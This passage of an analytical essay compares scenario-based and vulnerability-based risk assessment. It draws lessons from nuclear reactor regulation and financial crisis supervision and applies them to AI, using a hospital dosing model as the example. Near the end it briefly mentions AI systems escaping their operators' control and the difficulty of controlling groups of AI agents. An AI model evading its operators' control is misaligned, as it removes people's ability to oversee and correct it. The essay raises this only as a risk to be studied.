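Koessler and Schuett propose working in stages, starting with bow-tie analysis and using STPA only for complex problems. The hospitals could draw their bow-tie diagram in an afternoon and keep the longer analysis for the blood tests. One method can also reduce the work for the other. For example, if a dependency map shows that six triggers would all stop the same service in the same way, one scenario may be enough for all six.

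Combining the two methods can also create misplaced confidence. A ministry that receives two reports may assume that the second has checked the first. If the same team wrote both, its blind spots can lead both reports to miss the same risks, just as two AI models can share a common-cause failure. Having people who haven't read the scenarios compile the inventory would help, though it would cost more.

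### When the methods disagree

A combined analysis can also hide a decision about which method prevails. Many organisations rank risks in a matrix by severity and likelihood. For rare and highly uncertain risks, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing likelihood with vulnerability. Suppose a week-long national failure of the hospital model would be catastrophic, experts think it very unlikely, and the hospitals have no fallback. This risk might be a medium priority in the usual matrix, but it would be at the top of one that uses vulnerability. The choice between likelihood and vulnerability therefore decides which method prevails, and the minister may not be told about it.

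The best reply is to write down the rule for disagreements beforehand. Aviation regulators have such a rule. They refuse to certify an aircraft that can't climb after an engine failure, however reliable its engines are. Some AI laws also mix the methods. The ministry could require a tested fallback for any failure that could harm more than 1,000 patients, and use probability estimates to order all other repairs. Somebody still has to choose that threshold, and Touzet and colleagues leave such choices about tolerable risk to policymakers.

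A rule like this can waste money. Suppose a national failure would kill 2,000 people, a fallback would save all of them, and the same budget spent on night pharmacists would save ten lives every year. If experts put the chance of a national failure at 1 in 10,000 a year, the fallback saves an average of 0.2 lives a year, far fewer than the pharmacists. The fallback is better only if the true chance is above 1 in 200. The ministry can therefore choose the pharmacists without knowing the exact probability, as long as it has good reason to believe the chance is below 1 in 200. Such a reason would be hard to find for a model released last spring.

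## Can accident sequences be listed in advance? Evidence from nuclear power

The first nuclear regulators had much the same difficulty as the health ministry. They had to decide whether reactors were safe enough before anyone had the records needed to estimate the chance of an accident. American regulators began with general rules, later added long lists of accident sequences, and have argued ever since about how much weight to give the rules and the lists.

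One of their earliest rules dealt only with exposure. In the late 1940s, a government committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people away from each reactor by a distance that depended on its power:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A 250-megawatt reactor would need 5 miles of empty land in every direction. The committee could set this distance without knowing how an accident would happen, and it cited its own ignorance as the reason for such caution. But Bartel (2016) reports in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the zones did not fit even inside Hanford, the large, remote site in Washington State where the government made plutonium. Regulators had to look instead for safety measures inside the plant.

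### Rules that did not need probabilities

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, required designers to plan for a set of design-basis accidents. Engineers used their judgement to choose accidents they considered credible, such as a burst cooling pipe, the ejection of a control rod or the loss of power from the grid. Designers could ignore events that were possible but not credible, such as a meteor strike.

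The single-failure criterion is closer to the vulnerability method. It requires a safety system to keep working after any one of its parts fails, whatever the reason. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC's 1965 draft rules applied the criterion to the systems that shut a reactor down, and that the 1967 draft extended it to electric power and emergency cooling. Designers usually comply by installing duplicates. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four reasonably reliable engines than with one excellent engine, and is safer still if the four are of different types.

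The criterion does not protect against common-cause failures. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, pointed out that a typical reactor has a disturbance that requires a rapid shutdown about once a year. He estimated that the shutdown would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, partly because a shared defect could disable all the duplicates, as had already happened to the relays of a West German reactor. At that rate, a thousand reactors would have about one failed shutdown a year. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. A figure that small is hard to reach without assuming that duplicate parts fail independently, the mistake that the beta-factor model corrects.

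Both rules were based on defence in depth, the use of successive safeguards so that no single failure leads to disaster. Good construction should prevent accidents, safety systems should stop small ones from growing, and a containment building should hold whatever escapes from the reactor. But in 1966 engineers realised that these layers were not independent either. In the large new reactors, a melted core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment building.

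General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that the core would not melt, and the AEC moved some way towards this. Its 1965 draft had required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". General Electric also argued that the design-basis accidents left out small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident. The company had an interest in this argument because it wanted looser containment rules, but it turned out to be right about the small mishaps.

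### The Reactor Safety Study

Nobody could yet say how likely a meltdown was. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and, after polling experts, put its probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. In the mid-1960s, one estimate for the AEC was one major accident in every 500 years of operation, and another was between one in 100 million years and one in 10,000 trillion years.

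In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger effort. Nearly 60 experts worked on the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which appeared in its final form in 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, and the team tried to include every accident sequence that mattered.

The team combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a trigger, such as a leak, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works, so each path through the tree is one accident sequence. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safeguard to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

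Suppose a plant has a small leak once in 1,000 years. Either of two pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Suppose also that 1 time in 1,000, neither pump starts because the maintenance crew made the same mistake on both. The chance of no working pump is then about 0.0001 + 0.001, or 0.0011, and the whole sequence happens about once in 900,000 years. The plant satisfies the single-failure criterion, since either pump can fail without harm, but the shared mistake accounts for about ten-elevenths of the risk.

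The results surprised Rasmussen, who had expected to confirm the one-in-a-million figure. The 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. With the 1,000 reactors that planners then imagined, that would mean a meltdown about every 17 years instead of every 1,000 years. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, while the large pipe break that had dominated the design-basis rules contributed much less. The study also showed that station blackouts, in which a plant loses both the grid and its own emergency power, were important. But it found that most accidents would do less harm than many people had thought.

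In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis to review the study. They praised the fault trees and endorsed using such methods in regulation. They also agreed that regulators had paid too little attention to small leaks and human error. But they found that the study team had greatly underestimated its uncertainty. The team had examined only two plants, considered accidents only at full power, assumed unrealistically good evacuations, and dealt poorly with earthquakes and fires.

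The committee criticized the executive summary most harshly, because its claims went far beyond what the analysis could support. The summary compared the estimated risks of reactors with the risks of air crashes and natural disasters, for which there were much better records. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee, said decades later that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were more or less right. That is a strong endorsement from a former critic, but he could only judge the study against sequences that had been discovered by then.

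### Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC's withdrawal, on 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Bartel describes the accident roughly as follows:

1. At about four in the morning, the pumps in the secondary circuit, which carries heat away from the reactor, stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically.
2. The backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure, and an ambiguous indicator kept the operators from noticing.
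3. Nuclear fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so the pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened, as its designers intended, but then failed to close.
4. The control panel showed the valve as closed. The operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping through it, and they ignored alarms about the temperature in the containment building.
5. As the pressure fell, the remaining water boiled. The steam made the main coolant pumps vibrate, and the operators switched them off.
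6. The fuel overheated and began to melt. The melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and people outside the plant received no significant dose of radiation.

The stuck valve caused a small leak, the class of accident that the Reactor Safety Study had singled out, but the study had not listed this sequence. It had analysed the Surry plant, which had a Westinghouse reactor. Three Mile Island had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor with different steam generators, so sequences at the two plants are not directly comparable. The Surry analysis also included no case in which operators switched off pumps they needed because someone had misread a meter. It is easier to list the things an operator might forget to do than the harmful things a competent operator might do because of a misleading instrument.

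The list was still a better guide than the design-basis rules. Engineers had prepared mainly for a large break, in which the pressure collapses and automatic low-pressure pumps flood the core. In a small leak the pressure stays high, so the plant needs different pumps and depends more on its operators. Someone who took the study seriously in 1975 would have closely examined relief valves, control panels and training. The study also correctly predicted that the containment would hold in such an accident, though one accident is weak evidence for any probability estimate.

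The plant had a containment building because the AEC required one as a general rule, without first working out how operators might be misled. The building therefore protected people from an accident sequence that was missing from the most thorough list anyone had made.

### Structuralists and rationalists

After the accident, American regulators used both general rules and probabilistic risk assessment, which sometimes conflicted. J. N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis, Thomas Kress and Dana Powers described the two sides of this dispute in a paper attached to *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter of advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC.

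Structuralists derive safeguards by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" They want a balance between preventing accidents, stopping them quickly and limiting the harm. A plant must therefore have a containment building and an emergency plan, no matter how unlikely a meltdown seems.

Rationalists start by setting numerical limits, for example on how often a core may be damaged, and use risk assessment to show that the plant meets them. Then they ask how uncertain the analysis is and add safeguards to make up for what it may have missed. A strict rationalist might accept a plant with no containment building if its estimated risk were low enough and well enough understood.

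Sorensen and colleagues conceded that the structural approach had missed some important accidents. In their example, the high-pressure cooling circuit connects through closed valves to weaker pipes outside the containment building. If the valves fail, the pressure can burst those pipes and release water and radioactive material outside the containment. Each system may look satisfactory by itself, and engineers identified the danger only when they analysed the plant as a whole for risk assessment. The structural approach had also imposed some requirements that added little safety.

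They compromised by keeping the structural view for the main lines of defence and using the rationalist view for details. Regulators would always demand both prevention and containment, but could use risk assessment to decide, say, how strictly to control a particular valve. Where the assessment left something out, they would fall back on general safeguards. For example, fire risk assessments at the time ignored smoke damage, so the NRC could simply require smoke barriers.

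The advisory committee also proposed limits on uncertainty. If two designs had the same estimated frequency of radioactive releases but one estimate were much less certain, the design with the less certain estimate would need a better containment or a lower estimated frequency. This would make ignorance count against a design, which a single best estimate does not do. But the committee admitted that setting such limits would take considerable judgement, especially for uncertainties the analysis does not quantify. Sorensen and colleagues likewise found that neither approach offers a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough safeguards.

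They expected that the rationalist view would eventually provide the stronger foundation, once risk models could account for most of what matters. The next major accident, twelve years later, involved a failure that those models already included.

### Fukushima and FLEX

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, and emergency power was available to cool them. Then a tsunami more than 14 metres high disabled most of the plant's electrical systems, and all three cores melted.

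The Reactor Safety Study identified the loss of all power as a danger 36 years before the Fukushima accident. The United States did not adopt a rule about it until 1988. *Status of Fukushima Lessons* (Lochbaum, 2014) pointed out that the rule assumed power would return within a set time, typically four or eight hours. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. Fukushima's designers likewise assumed too small a tsunami. In both cases, people had foreseen the danger but underestimated how severe it could be.

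In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a much longer loss of power. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, set out its plan for doing this, called FLEX, in the *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012). The institute considered the range of events beyond a plant's design to be essentially unlimited, so the plan starts from a failed state, and "no specific initiating event is used." In that state, every reactor on the site has lost its alternating-current power and its normal access to the water that carries its heat away, and neither is expected back soon.

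To keep the fuel cool for as long as necessary, operators first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept on the site, and finally bring in more from elsewhere. The same pumps could help after an earthquake, a tornado or something nobody has thought of.

FLEX planners still make many assumptions about the event. They assume that the reactors shut down successfully, the spent fuel pools stay intact, everyone on the site is available to help, and nobody is attacking the plant. They also assume that equipment designed to withstand floods, earthquakes and high winds survives, and that no unrelated failure happens at the same time. Planners must also protect the portable equipment, and they consider five classes of hazard when doing so: earthquakes, floods, storms, extreme cold and extreme heat.

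Lochbaum examined how the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts proposed to apply FLEX. The plan had strengths, including spare equipment, two separate connection points for the pumps and two storage sheds about 2,400 feet apart. But the pumps worked only at low pressure, so operators would have to lower the reactor's pressure by other means before they could use either connection. One tornado could destroy both sheds. The plant also had only one machine for clearing debris, and NRC reviewers warned that it might not open a path to the pumps and generators in time.

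Edwin Lyman, a physicist in the same group, objected to the starting point itself. Lyman (2015), in *UCS Perspectives on NRC and Industry Actions in Response to Fukushima*, called it "an artificial, stylized event" and proposed that inspectors test plants against a series of different scenarios, much as they already stage mock attacks to test the guards. He also quoted Bryan Ford of the power company Entergy, who disliked having to assume a total loss of power even when studying a flood that might not cause one. Ford wanted a response suited to the actual state of the plant. Both men wanted more attention to particular scenarios, but Lyman wanted to make the tests broader, while Ford wanted to let plants prepare for less.

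The longest dispute was about the size of floods and earthquakes. After Fukushima, the NRC had plants recalculate these hazards with modern methods. About two-thirds faced flood hazards beyond those in their original design, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019). At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new flood level from intense local rain was more than 25 feet higher than in the original design. NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required plants to protect their FLEX equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement.

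The majority replied that the 2012 order already provided adequate protection and that no new information showed otherwise, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019). The NRC's final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), adds that the original flood calculations included cautious assumptions to provide a margin, and that the agency could still order changes at individual plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute said that plants had added more than $4 billion of equipment for extreme events. Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, answered in a letter the NRC published (2019) that the equipment improves safety only if it works when operators need it, and that the new rule let plants prepare for outdated hazards.

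Baran's argument is hard to rebut for any safeguard meant to work whatever the cause. A portable pump can help after many triggers, but not after a flood that carries it away. The majority's reply may be adequate at plants where the old margin covers the new flood estimate, but it is less convincing at a plant where the new estimate is 25 feet higher.

Safeguards may also weaken with time. Lochbaum (2015), in *Presentation to NRC Commission on Lessons from Fukushima*, warned that owners could gradually cut back on FLEX equipment because it was exempt from the strict controls on equipment for design-basis accidents. There was some reason for concern about plants' own checks. Inspections at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant had missed more than 100 flood defects that an actual event later revealed.

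### From reactors to AI

In nuclear power, listing accident sequences exposed weaknesses that general rules had missed, including small leaks and the pipes that bypass the containment. General safeguards also covered causes that were not on the lists, as the containment did at Three Mile Island. The evidence for this second claim is weaker. FLEX has not been tested in an accident like Fukushima, where Japan's layers of defence failed to keep radioactive material inside the plant.

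Some of these methods apply directly to AI. The hospitals could draw a fault tree for a dangerous dose without estimating the probability of any branch, and it would still show which single faults defeat several checks. They could also adapt FLEX's starting point by assuming that every hospital loses the model indefinitely, without specifying a cause. Three Mile Island suggests a second starting point, in which the model is running but wrongly indicates that all is well.

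The probability estimates carry over to AI much less well. Reactor engineers know the temperature at which their fuel melts and have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Even so, when Lochbaum compared calculations of the risk from serious safety events over 15 years, the industry's figure was never more than half the NRC's. An AI supplier can replace a model overnight, and the old model's failure record may be a poor guide to how often the new one will fail.

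Another advantage of reactors is that a core melts because it produces too much heat or loses too much cooling, so thousands of accident sequences pass through one of two conditions. FLEX can therefore focus on water and power, whatever the trigger. A general-purpose AI model can contribute to an overdose, a cyberattack or a market crash, which have no such condition in common. A single service that uses AI is more like a reactor. The hospitals can at least name the function they have to preserve, which is getting the right dose to each patient.

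## Do weaknesses give warning before the trigger is known? Evidence from finance

Banking crises do not all pass through one physical condition, so financial supervisors have no equivalent of a reactor's cooling water. A dishonest trader, a fall in house prices or a distant war can each start one. But supervisors have a record of dozens of past crises, which the early nuclear regulators lacked and the health ministry lacks. Economists can use this record to check whether a measure of weakness rose before crises, and how often it rose when no crisis followed.

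### Shocks and vulnerabilities

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, three economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set out a version of the vulnerability method for finance. In *Financial Stability Monitoring*, Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2013) argued that shocks, their word for triggers, are hard to predict by definition, but that the weaknesses amplifying them build up over time, so supervisors can watch them.

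They proposed watching five weaknesses. One is leverage, or how much a bank borrows compared with its own money. If a bank has $100 of assets and only $5 of its own money, a 6% loss on those assets ruins it, while a bank with $10 of its own survives. Another is short-term funding. A bank that borrows for a week and lends for ten years is in trouble if its lenders all want their money back. Supervisors can also watch how closely firms are connected, because one firm's losses may spread to others, and how complex their arrangements are, because lenders who can't tell who will bear the losses may stop lending to everyone. Finally, they can look for underpriced risk. When investors accept very little extra return for holding risky assets, prices can fall a long way.

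Banks tend to borrow too much. When deciding whether to borrow more, a bank considers the cost of its own bankruptcy, but not the damage to other banks if it has to sell its assets in a hurry. The hospitals have the same problem, since each one saves money by choosing the most popular AI supplier but doesn't pay for the added national risk.

The Federal Reserve's *Purpose and Framework*, which introduces its regular stability reports, lists four similar categories: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in financial firms, and funding that investors could withdraw quickly. Its staff also study some scenarios of plausible near-term shocks, and the Federal Reserve admits that the framework may miss risks that are new or hard to measure. In her May 2025 speech *A View on Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook gave the reason for concentrating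 on weaknesses: policies that reduce vulnerabilities "do not require foreknowledge of any particular shocks".

### The price of safety in calm years

Adrian and colleagues also explained why a vulnerable system can look attractive. Their model has three quantities: the size of the shock, s, the vulnerability of the system, v, and the price of risk, p, which is the extra return that investors demand for taking risks. When p is high, businesses and households find it expensive to borrow. The model makes three assumptions:

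1. p rises with s.
2. p rises faster with s when v is high.
3. When s is low, p is lower in a more vulnerable system.

They drew the relationship as a graph. A simple formula that behaves in the same way is

p = 10 − 2v + vs

| | No shock (s = 0) | Large shock (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| More vulnerable system (v = 3) | 4 | 34 |
| Less vulnerable system (v = 1) | 8 | 18 |

In a calm year, credit costs half as much in the vulnerable system as in the safer one. Banks in the vulnerable system hold little idle money and borrow cheaply for short periods. After a large shock, credit costs almost twice as much there as in the safer system.

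Reducing vulnerability therefore raises the price of risk in every calm year, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often large shocks come. If a fraction q of years have a large shock and the rest have none, the average price of risk is 4 + 30q in the vulnerable system and 8 + 10q in the safer one. The safer system has the lower average price only if large shocks come more often than one year in five. But a very high price of risk can close businesses that would survive a moderately high one. If harm grows with the square of p, the safer system does less harm as long as large shocks come more often than about one year in 18. The fragility test described earlier is meant to detect this kind of accelerating harm.

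Anat Admati, Martin Hellwig and other economists dispute the third assumption. They argue that banks could raise more of their funding from shareholders without making credit more expensive, because shareholders in a safer bank bear less risk and should accept a lower return. If so, banks could become safer at no cost to borrowers. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge this argument. A similar fix is harder to find for the hospitals, because a manual fallback takes up pharmacists' time every week, even when the model works.

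### How often the warnings are right

Several officials who managed the 2008 crisis concluded that such crises are unpredictable. Henry Paulson, then US Treasury Secretary, said their cause, timing and severity are all unpredictable. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, tested this claim using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or when lenders suddenly withdrew large amounts of short-term funding from banks. By that definition, a crisis began in about 4% of country-years.

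Their warning does not depend on triggers. A country enters what they call the "red zone" when debt and asset prices have both risen quickly over the previous three years. For businesses, growth in debt relative to GDP has to be in the top fifth of the whole sample, and growth in share prices in the top third. That means debt has risen by about 9 percentage points of GDP and share prices by about 30% after inflation. A second red zone uses household debt and house prices in the same way.

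The chance of a crisis within three years was about 7% in normal times, when neither debt nor asset prices were growing unusually fast, and roughly 40% in either danger zone. The false-alarm rate can be calculated from the number of country-years in each zone.

| Warning | Country-years | Crisis within three years | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75 | 34 (45%) | 41 (55%) |
| Household | 114 | 42 (37%) | 72 (63%) |
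| Either | 170 | 61 (36%) | 109 (64%) |
| Both at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 4 (21%) |

At least one of the two warnings came in the three years before 32 of the 50 crises (64%). A supervisor who waited for both would have had few false alarms but would have missed most of the crises. Greenwood and colleagues also tried a "yellow zone" with lower thresholds. It gave warnings before 41 of the 50 crises, but four out of five warnings were false. Seven of the nine crises it missed came soon after an earlier crisis, before debt and prices had had time to boom again.

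Rapid growth in debt or share prices alone was a much weaker warning sign. When business debt grew very fast but share prices grew at a middling rate, a crisis followed within three years 19% of the time. When share prices grew very fast but debt grew at a middling rate, a crisis followed 11% of the time. An inventory that scores each weakness separately can miss the greater risk when both occur together.

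The warning is also imprecise about timing. In the business danger zone, the chance of a crisis was 13% within one year and 45% within three. The United States was in the household danger zone from 2002 to 2006 and its crisis came in 2007, so anyone who raised the alarm in 2002 would have looked wrong for about five years. Paulson was largely right about timing, and the warning does not identify the cause. Neither limit means that crises are "bolts from the sky", a view Greenwood and colleagues reject.

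Weaknesses in other countries can also put a country in danger. In 2007 Germany was far from both danger zones, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each one. Once Greenwood and colleagues took those other countries into account, they estimated a 37% chance that Germany would have a crisis within three years, and it had one in 2008.

These results could reflect hindsight, because the thresholds come from data for the whole period, which a supervisor in 1985 could not have had. However, the results were similar when each year's thresholds came only from earlier data, and when the analysis ended before the 2008 crisis.

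### Whether to act on a warning that is usually false

A warning with a 64% false-alarm rate may still be worth acting on, because crises are so expensive. Greenwood and colleagues put the total cost of a crisis at about 150% of one year's GDP, since output often never returns to its old path. They considered a strong measure, such as making banks hold much more capital, that would reduce the severity of a coming crisis by 30% and would cost 1% of GDP a year for two years if no crisis was coming.

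If governments had taken this measure after all 170 warnings, making 32 crises 30% less severe would have saved 32 × 45%, or 1,440% of a year's GDP. The 109 false alarms would have cost 109 × 2%, or 218%. Greenwood (2024) calculated in *Predictable Financial Crises*, a talk on the same research, that doing nothing would be better only if the measure reduced the severity of a crisis by as little as 2.2%.

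The weak point is the 30%, which is an assumption. Greenwood and colleagues say they lack rigorous estimates of how much such measures help or cost. They also note that economies grew at nearly normal rates after false alarms, and take this as a hint that false alarms cost little. But growth after a false alarm mostly shows that the boom did not end in a crisis, not what a government would have lost by cutting the boom short.

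The researchers also count a false alarm when a government sees the warning, tightens its rules and avoids a crisis. Greenwood points out that good policy therefore makes crises look less predictable than they are. Nobody knows how many of the 109 false alarms were crises that governments prevented.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Supervisors also use scenarios, mainly in stress tests. In two of the best-known failures of American supervision, the scenario assumed changes that were too mild or in the wrong direction.

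Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that buy or guarantee American home loans. In 1992 Congress ordered their regulator to design a stress test, which came into force a decade later. Each company had to show that it could survive ten years of heavy loan losses combined with a large rise or fall in interest rates. The regulator based the losses on one of the worst regional records available, for loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Both companies were still passing in early 2008. In September the government had to take control of them, and the Treasury eventually paid them about $190 billion, though they later paid back more than that.

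Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists in the Federal Reserve system, later found two main faults in the test. The regulator had never updated the statistical model that predicted defaults, even though lending had changed a great deal, and the scenario's fall in house prices was too small. As at Fukushima, the people in charge had anticipated the right kind of event but underestimated how severe it could be.

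A plain measure of leverage would have been more alarming. Congress's commission on the crisis calculated that by the end of 2007 the two companies had $75 of loans and guarantees for every dollar of their own capital. A loss of about 1.3% would wipe out that capital, whether it came from house prices, interest rates or fraud. But the law had allowed them to operate with very little capital since the 1990s, so their leverage would have looked alarming for more than a decade. Critics did warn about it, and the companies kept growing.

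### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value, by about 6% per percentage point if they have about six years to run. The bank planned to hold about $91 billion of bonds to maturity, so a 3-point rise meant a loss of roughly 18%, or $16 billion. At the end of 2022 it reported a $15 billion loss on these bonds, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave this loss out of its capital as long as it did not sell the bonds.

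The bank would have to sell these bonds if depositors withdrew enough money. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 94% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for about $100 billion more on the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

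The Federal Reserve's stress tests would probably not have revealed the danger. The severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with 10% unemployment and very low interest rates, and low rates are good for a bank that holds many long-term bonds. In any case, the bank had grown so recently that its first official test was not due until 2024.

The vulnerability measures were much better. Cook names heavy reliance on uninsured deposits as a key vulnerability of the banks that failed that month, and says unrealised losses on their assets set off the withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank had published both figures in its accounts. Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru estimated soon afterwards that about 10% of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but that only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured money. As with debt and asset prices, a supervisor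 had to look at the two weaknesses together. But Jiang and her colleagues did this work after the collapse, when they already knew which two to combine.

Federal Reserve supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses before it failed. According to a review by the Fed's vice chair, Michael Barr, published in April 2023, the bank had 31 open supervisory criticisms when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had criticised its planning for withdrawals in 2021 and its modelling of interest-rate risk in late 2022. When the bank's own model showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would stay, which reduced the reported risk.

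In his review, Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but also supervisors who did not appreciate how serious the problems were and did not force the bank to fix them quickly. Congress and the Federal Reserve had relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018 and 2019, and supervisors felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting. It was also hard to tell from unrealised losses which banks would fail. American banks together had more than $600 billion of these losses at the end of 2022, and nearly all of the banks survived. An examiner who demanded expensive changes at every bank with large losses would mostly have imposed them on banks that were not about to fail.

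Cook's speech also lists the bank's collapse among recent shocks, alongside the pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The collapse was a shock to other banks. A trigger for the whole system can result from a weakness that someone could have measured in one part of it.

### Where stress tests have worked

The strongest evidence for stress tests comes from the spring of 2009, when investors suspected that several large American banks were insolvent but didn't know which. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest against a hypothetical recession worse than most forecasters expected. They estimated losses of about $600 billion over two years, published the result for each bank, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion in new capital. The Treasury promised to supply whatever those banks could not raise. Most of the ten raised the money from private investors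 within months, and fear of further collapses receded.

The test's adverse scenario slightly underestimated unemployment, which averaged 9.3% in 2009, compared with 8.9% in the scenario. It helped that the crisis had already begun, so regulators did not have to guess the trigger, only find out which banks could not withstand the crisis. The promise of public money also helped, because investors could believe a bank's bad results without expecting it to fail. The 2009 tests are therefore good evidence that a scenario can measure weaknesses and get people to repair them, but poor evidence that it can anticipate a new kind of crisis.

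The pandemic is a better test of that. No official bank scenario had included the closure of much of the economy, and American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, well above the 10% peak in that year's severe scenario. But a decade of annual stress tests had made the large banks hold far more capital than in 2008, and they kept lending. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, so the capital they held to survive a recession scenario had also prepared them for the pandemic. Huge government payments to households and businesses also kept borrowers from defaulting, and nobody can say how the banks would have done without that support.

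Adrian, Covitz and Liang proposed combining the two methods in *A Framework to Monitor Financial Stability*, a set of slides from April 2012. They would first identify possible shocks from scenarios and then ask what would amplify them. They described stress-test results as the best forward-looking measure of whether a large bank might default. The reverse stress tests discussed earlier also combine the two methods.

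### Central banks and the AI boom

Central banks now apply this approach to AI, especially to the borrowing that funds it. Their tone has changed quickly. Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025) reported that Philip Jefferson, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, did not see the hallmarks of the dot-com bubble in the AI boom. A year later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank said that trouble in one area had become more likely to spread to others, and that several vulnerabilities might cause trouble at once. It did not predict what would trigger that trouble, and it added that the British system had been resilient so far.

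The Bank of England expects the biggest cloud-computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve found the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related borrowers.

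In "circular" financing, a chip designer might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the designer's chips. The designer reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The AI company then borrows against the chips, and the designer guarantees the lender that they will still be worth $4 billion in a few years. If the AI company fails, the designer can lose its investment, its customer and up to $4 billion on the guarantee. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that such deals make it hard to judge the real demand for AI.

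Yet the danger-zone warning, which has the longest record, would probably not be triggered for the United States, because it requires debt to rise, however high share prices go. AI-related borrowing made up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report. But total business debt and household debt are both still falling slowly relative to GDP. The boom may be less dangerous than it looks, since the largest companies have paid for much of it from their profits. Or the danger may lie in future leases and guarantees, which the debt figures leave out. A supervisor would need to examine those contracts to find out which.

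In her May 2026 speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) considered AI both through familiar vulnerabilities and as a possible shock. She thought even very ambitious borrowing plans would be unlikely to return leverage to its peak before the 2008 crisis. She also mentioned the fear that AI trading programs will buy and sell together, but cited a laboratory experiment by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people do. That result is mildly reassuring about one mechanism, though a stylised experiment is very different from a market in which many firms use the same few models.

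Scenarios are also useful in this work. Two months earlier, Cook had argued that ordinary stress tests capture only the first losses at individual banks, and that supervisors should also work through unlikely events such as AI falling short of investors' expectations, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Touts Benefits of Scenario Analysis to Strengthen Financial Stability*.

### Too few AI crises to learn from

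Most of these warnings are about people borrowing money to build AI. The financial record is relevant to them because the boom is comparable to earlier ones in railways, telephone networks and housing. It is much less relevant to AI systems that give wrong doses or escape their operators' control. The Bank of England also raises some of these dangers, including the difficulty of controlling groups of AI agents and the dependence of many firms on the same technology, but it has no set of fifty past crises to test them against.

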